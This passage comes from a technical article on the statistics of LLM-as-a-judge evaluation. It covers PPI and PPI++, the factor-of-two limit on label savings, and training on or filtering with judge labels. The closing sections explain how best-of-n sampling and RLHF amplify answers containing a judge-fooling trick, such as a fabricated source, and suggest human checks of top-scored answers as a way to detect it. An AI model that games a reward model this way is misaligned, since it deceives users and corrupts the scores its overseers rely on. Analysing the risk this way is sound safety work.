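
The last two columns always differ by 1, the value of counting the human label itself. The table also shows why Lee and colleagues found an 85% threshold, below which a researcher who uses labels only for calibration would do better without the judge.

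The gain is smaller when judge verdicts are scarce. With N unlabelled items and n labelled ones, we replace r² with r² / (1 + n/N). When N = n, a judge with a correlation of 0.8 makes each label worth 1.47 instead of 2.78.

Researchers need to compute the correlation with labels coded to match the quantity they want to estimate. In the earlier example in which system X won 90% of pairs, the correlation is 0.80 with labels coded by position but 0.44 with labels coded by system. The 0.44 applies when estimating how often X wins, so each label is worth 1.25, not 2.78. To estimate the gap between two models' scores on the same prompts, researchers need the correlation across prompts between the human and judged score differences.

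Basic PPI, with λ fixed at 1, can give a noisier estimate than using the human labels alone. When the judge's verdicts are plentiful, the variance per human label is the rate of disagreement minus the square of the judge's bias. If human labels are evenly split, their own variance is 0.25, so an unbiased judge has to agree with people more than 75% of the time to help. For a behaviour with a true rate of 5%, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so an unbiased judge has to agree more than 95.25% of the time.

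In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI++ has the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no labels and large samples, followed by basic PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. They tested the methods on Chatbot Arena battles between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pairing had 414 to 494 battles, and the methods used human votes on only 10% of them. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

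PPI++ was clearly the better method, but it probably saved no labels in this test. The 90% interval for a plain average is at most 26 points wide with 41 votes and 24 points wide with 49. The judges, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, were too weak to improve on that. When J is 0.14 and labels are nearly balanced, each label used with PPI++ gives as much precision as about 1.02 labels in a plain average.

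PPI++ also requires a labelled sample that is representative of the test items. Lee and colleagues show that basic PPI becomes biased if the true rate differs between the sample and the test items. For example, the earlier judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 looks unbiased on a calibration set where 75% of answers are correct, because it accepts 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 75% of them. On a test set where 50% are correct, it accepts 60%, and PPI leaves this figure unchanged. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50% because it takes only the TPR and FPR from the calibration set. It is therefore better for reusing old labels on new data, as long as those two rates are stable.

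Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen applied PPI++ with separate labels for each model. The estimated maths gap was −0.9 points, close to the true gap of +0.3. The biology estimate had the correct sign but was too large, at +14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true gap of +4.8.

### The factor-of-two limit

Judges would be most useful for evaluating new models that are better than any existing judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at most halve the number of human labels required. This limit holds for every method that gives an unbiased estimate, however many judge verdicts are available.

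We can derive it for answers that are either right or wrong. Let b be the model's true score, and suppose that the judge's verdict on an answer is right no more often than the answers themselves. The judge then makes errors on a share of at least 1 − b of the answers. The best case for the correlation is that it makes exactly this many and they are all wrong rejections. It then accepts a share b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1 of the answers, all of them correct, and the formula for phi gives:

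r² = 1 − 1 / (2b)

Each human label is therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) = 2b labels, which is always less than 2. For a model that scores 80%, the limit is 1.6 labels.

The same calculation applies to safety tests. If 99% of a model's replies are harmless, then b is 0.99, and the limit holds for any judge that is right on 99% of replies or fewer. Such a judge may be excellent by ordinary standards, but it agrees with people no more often than a rule that calls every reply harmless. Judge Eight, which agreed with people on 92% of replies in a set that was 95% harmless, has a correlation of 0.55 and makes each human label worth 1.43 labels.

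The limit does not apply to a judge that is better at grading answers than the model is at producing them, for example because it can consult a reference solution. The limit is also less restrictive in a close contest between two systems, where b is near 0.5 and most judges are right more often than that. Saving more than half still requires a correlation above 0.71, or about 85% agreement when the labels are balanced.

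Dorner and colleagues measured the actual savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. Savings of more than half were rare and occurred only when one of the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. They also prove a somewhat weaker version of the limit for judges that give graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

Researchers could avoid the limit by accepting biased estimates, since a bias that is the same for every model doesn't change the ranking. But they would need human labels on each model to check that the bias is the same.

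### Training on a judge's labels

Developers can have a judge label preference pairs and train a model on them. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, a pair that people would decide 70 to 30 gets labels that split 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 to 38. The answer people prefer still gets the majority, so random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. The majority's margin over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, a factor of 0.6, so detecting it takes roughly 1 / 0.6² = 2.8 times as many pairs.

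More data can't correct a systematic error. If a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs because it prefers the longer answer, a model trained on its judgments learns to write longer answers. A judge that makes random errors on 20% of pairs also has 80% agreement, but it would train a quite different model.

Developers can also have a judge filter a model's answers and train only on those it accepts. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the original odds multiplied by TPR / FPR. Suppose half of the answers are correct:

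| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| TPR | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| FPR | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of answers accepted | 60% | 35% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 86% |

The strict judge has lower agreement and a lower J, but it produces a training set with a smaller share of wrong answers. It also discards more correct answers, which hardly matters if generating new ones takes little compute. Precision is therefore more informative than agreement or J for filtering.

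### Optimising against a judge's score

Best-of-n sampling, a simpler alternative to RLHF, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favor answers with unusually high scores, including any that the judge greatly overrates.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a trick, such as a fabricated source, that makes a judge score them above all others. People prefer any other answer. On pairs without the trick, the judge agrees with people 85% of the time. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one answer with the trick, so the judge's overall agreement is about 83%. A test on 500 pairs, with a margin of error of three points, could easily miss the difference. Best-of-n sampling selects an answer with the trick whenever at least one of the n answers contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

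| Answers to choose from | Selected answers with the trick |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how often the model produces each kind of answer. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a number proportional to e^(score/β). If the trick adds 1 to the score and β is 0.1, the odds of an answer with the trick rise by a factor of about 22,000. If 1 in 100 answers used the trick before training, more than 99 in 100 would use it under the ideal solution.

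Selection also favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality. The judge then orders about 80% of random pairs correctly. If a perfect judge picked the best of 16 answers, its choice would be 1.77 standard deviations above average quality, on average, but this judge's choice would be only 0.8 × 1.77 ≈ 1.41 above. Choosing from more answers still raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. With the judge that rewards the trick, quality eventually falls, even though that judge orders more random pairs correctly.

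Experiments on reward models also suggest that accuracy is an incomplete guide to training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a synthetic setting where they could measure the true quality of the optimised models. Accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with that quality, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce models that differed considerably in quality. How well accuracy predicted quality also depended on how they measured accuracy.

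Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify a different problem. They prove that training can be extremely slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the model currently produces. A simple case shows why. If the model gives one of two answers with probability p, the training signal that favours the better one is:

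p × (1 − p) × difference in scores

Suppose p is 0.5. A reward model that scores the answers 0.50 and 0.51 gives a signal of 0.0025, and one that scores them 0.2 and 0.8 gives a signal of 0.15, which is 60 times stronger. Both have the same accuracy on this pair. A less accurate reward model with larger score differences can therefore improve the language model faster, at least at first. The paper's experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support the theory. They also show that a reward model can suit one language model and not another, because different language models produce different answers, which accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't reflect.

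RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), makes the accuracy test harder by asking reward models to pick the best of four answers instead of two. Scores were about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, since a judge that prefers the best answer to each of the other three 90% of the time, independently, picks it out of the four only 73% of the time. Scores on the new benchmark correlated well with the results of best-of-n sampling. They were less predictive of reinforcement learning results, which also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained shared a base model.

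Developers can test for overrated answers by having people check the answers that the judge scores highest, and repeating the check as training changes the model. In the example with the trick, 50 random answers would probably contain at most one flawed answer, while 50 answers that each scored highest out of 64 would contain about 24 flawed ones.
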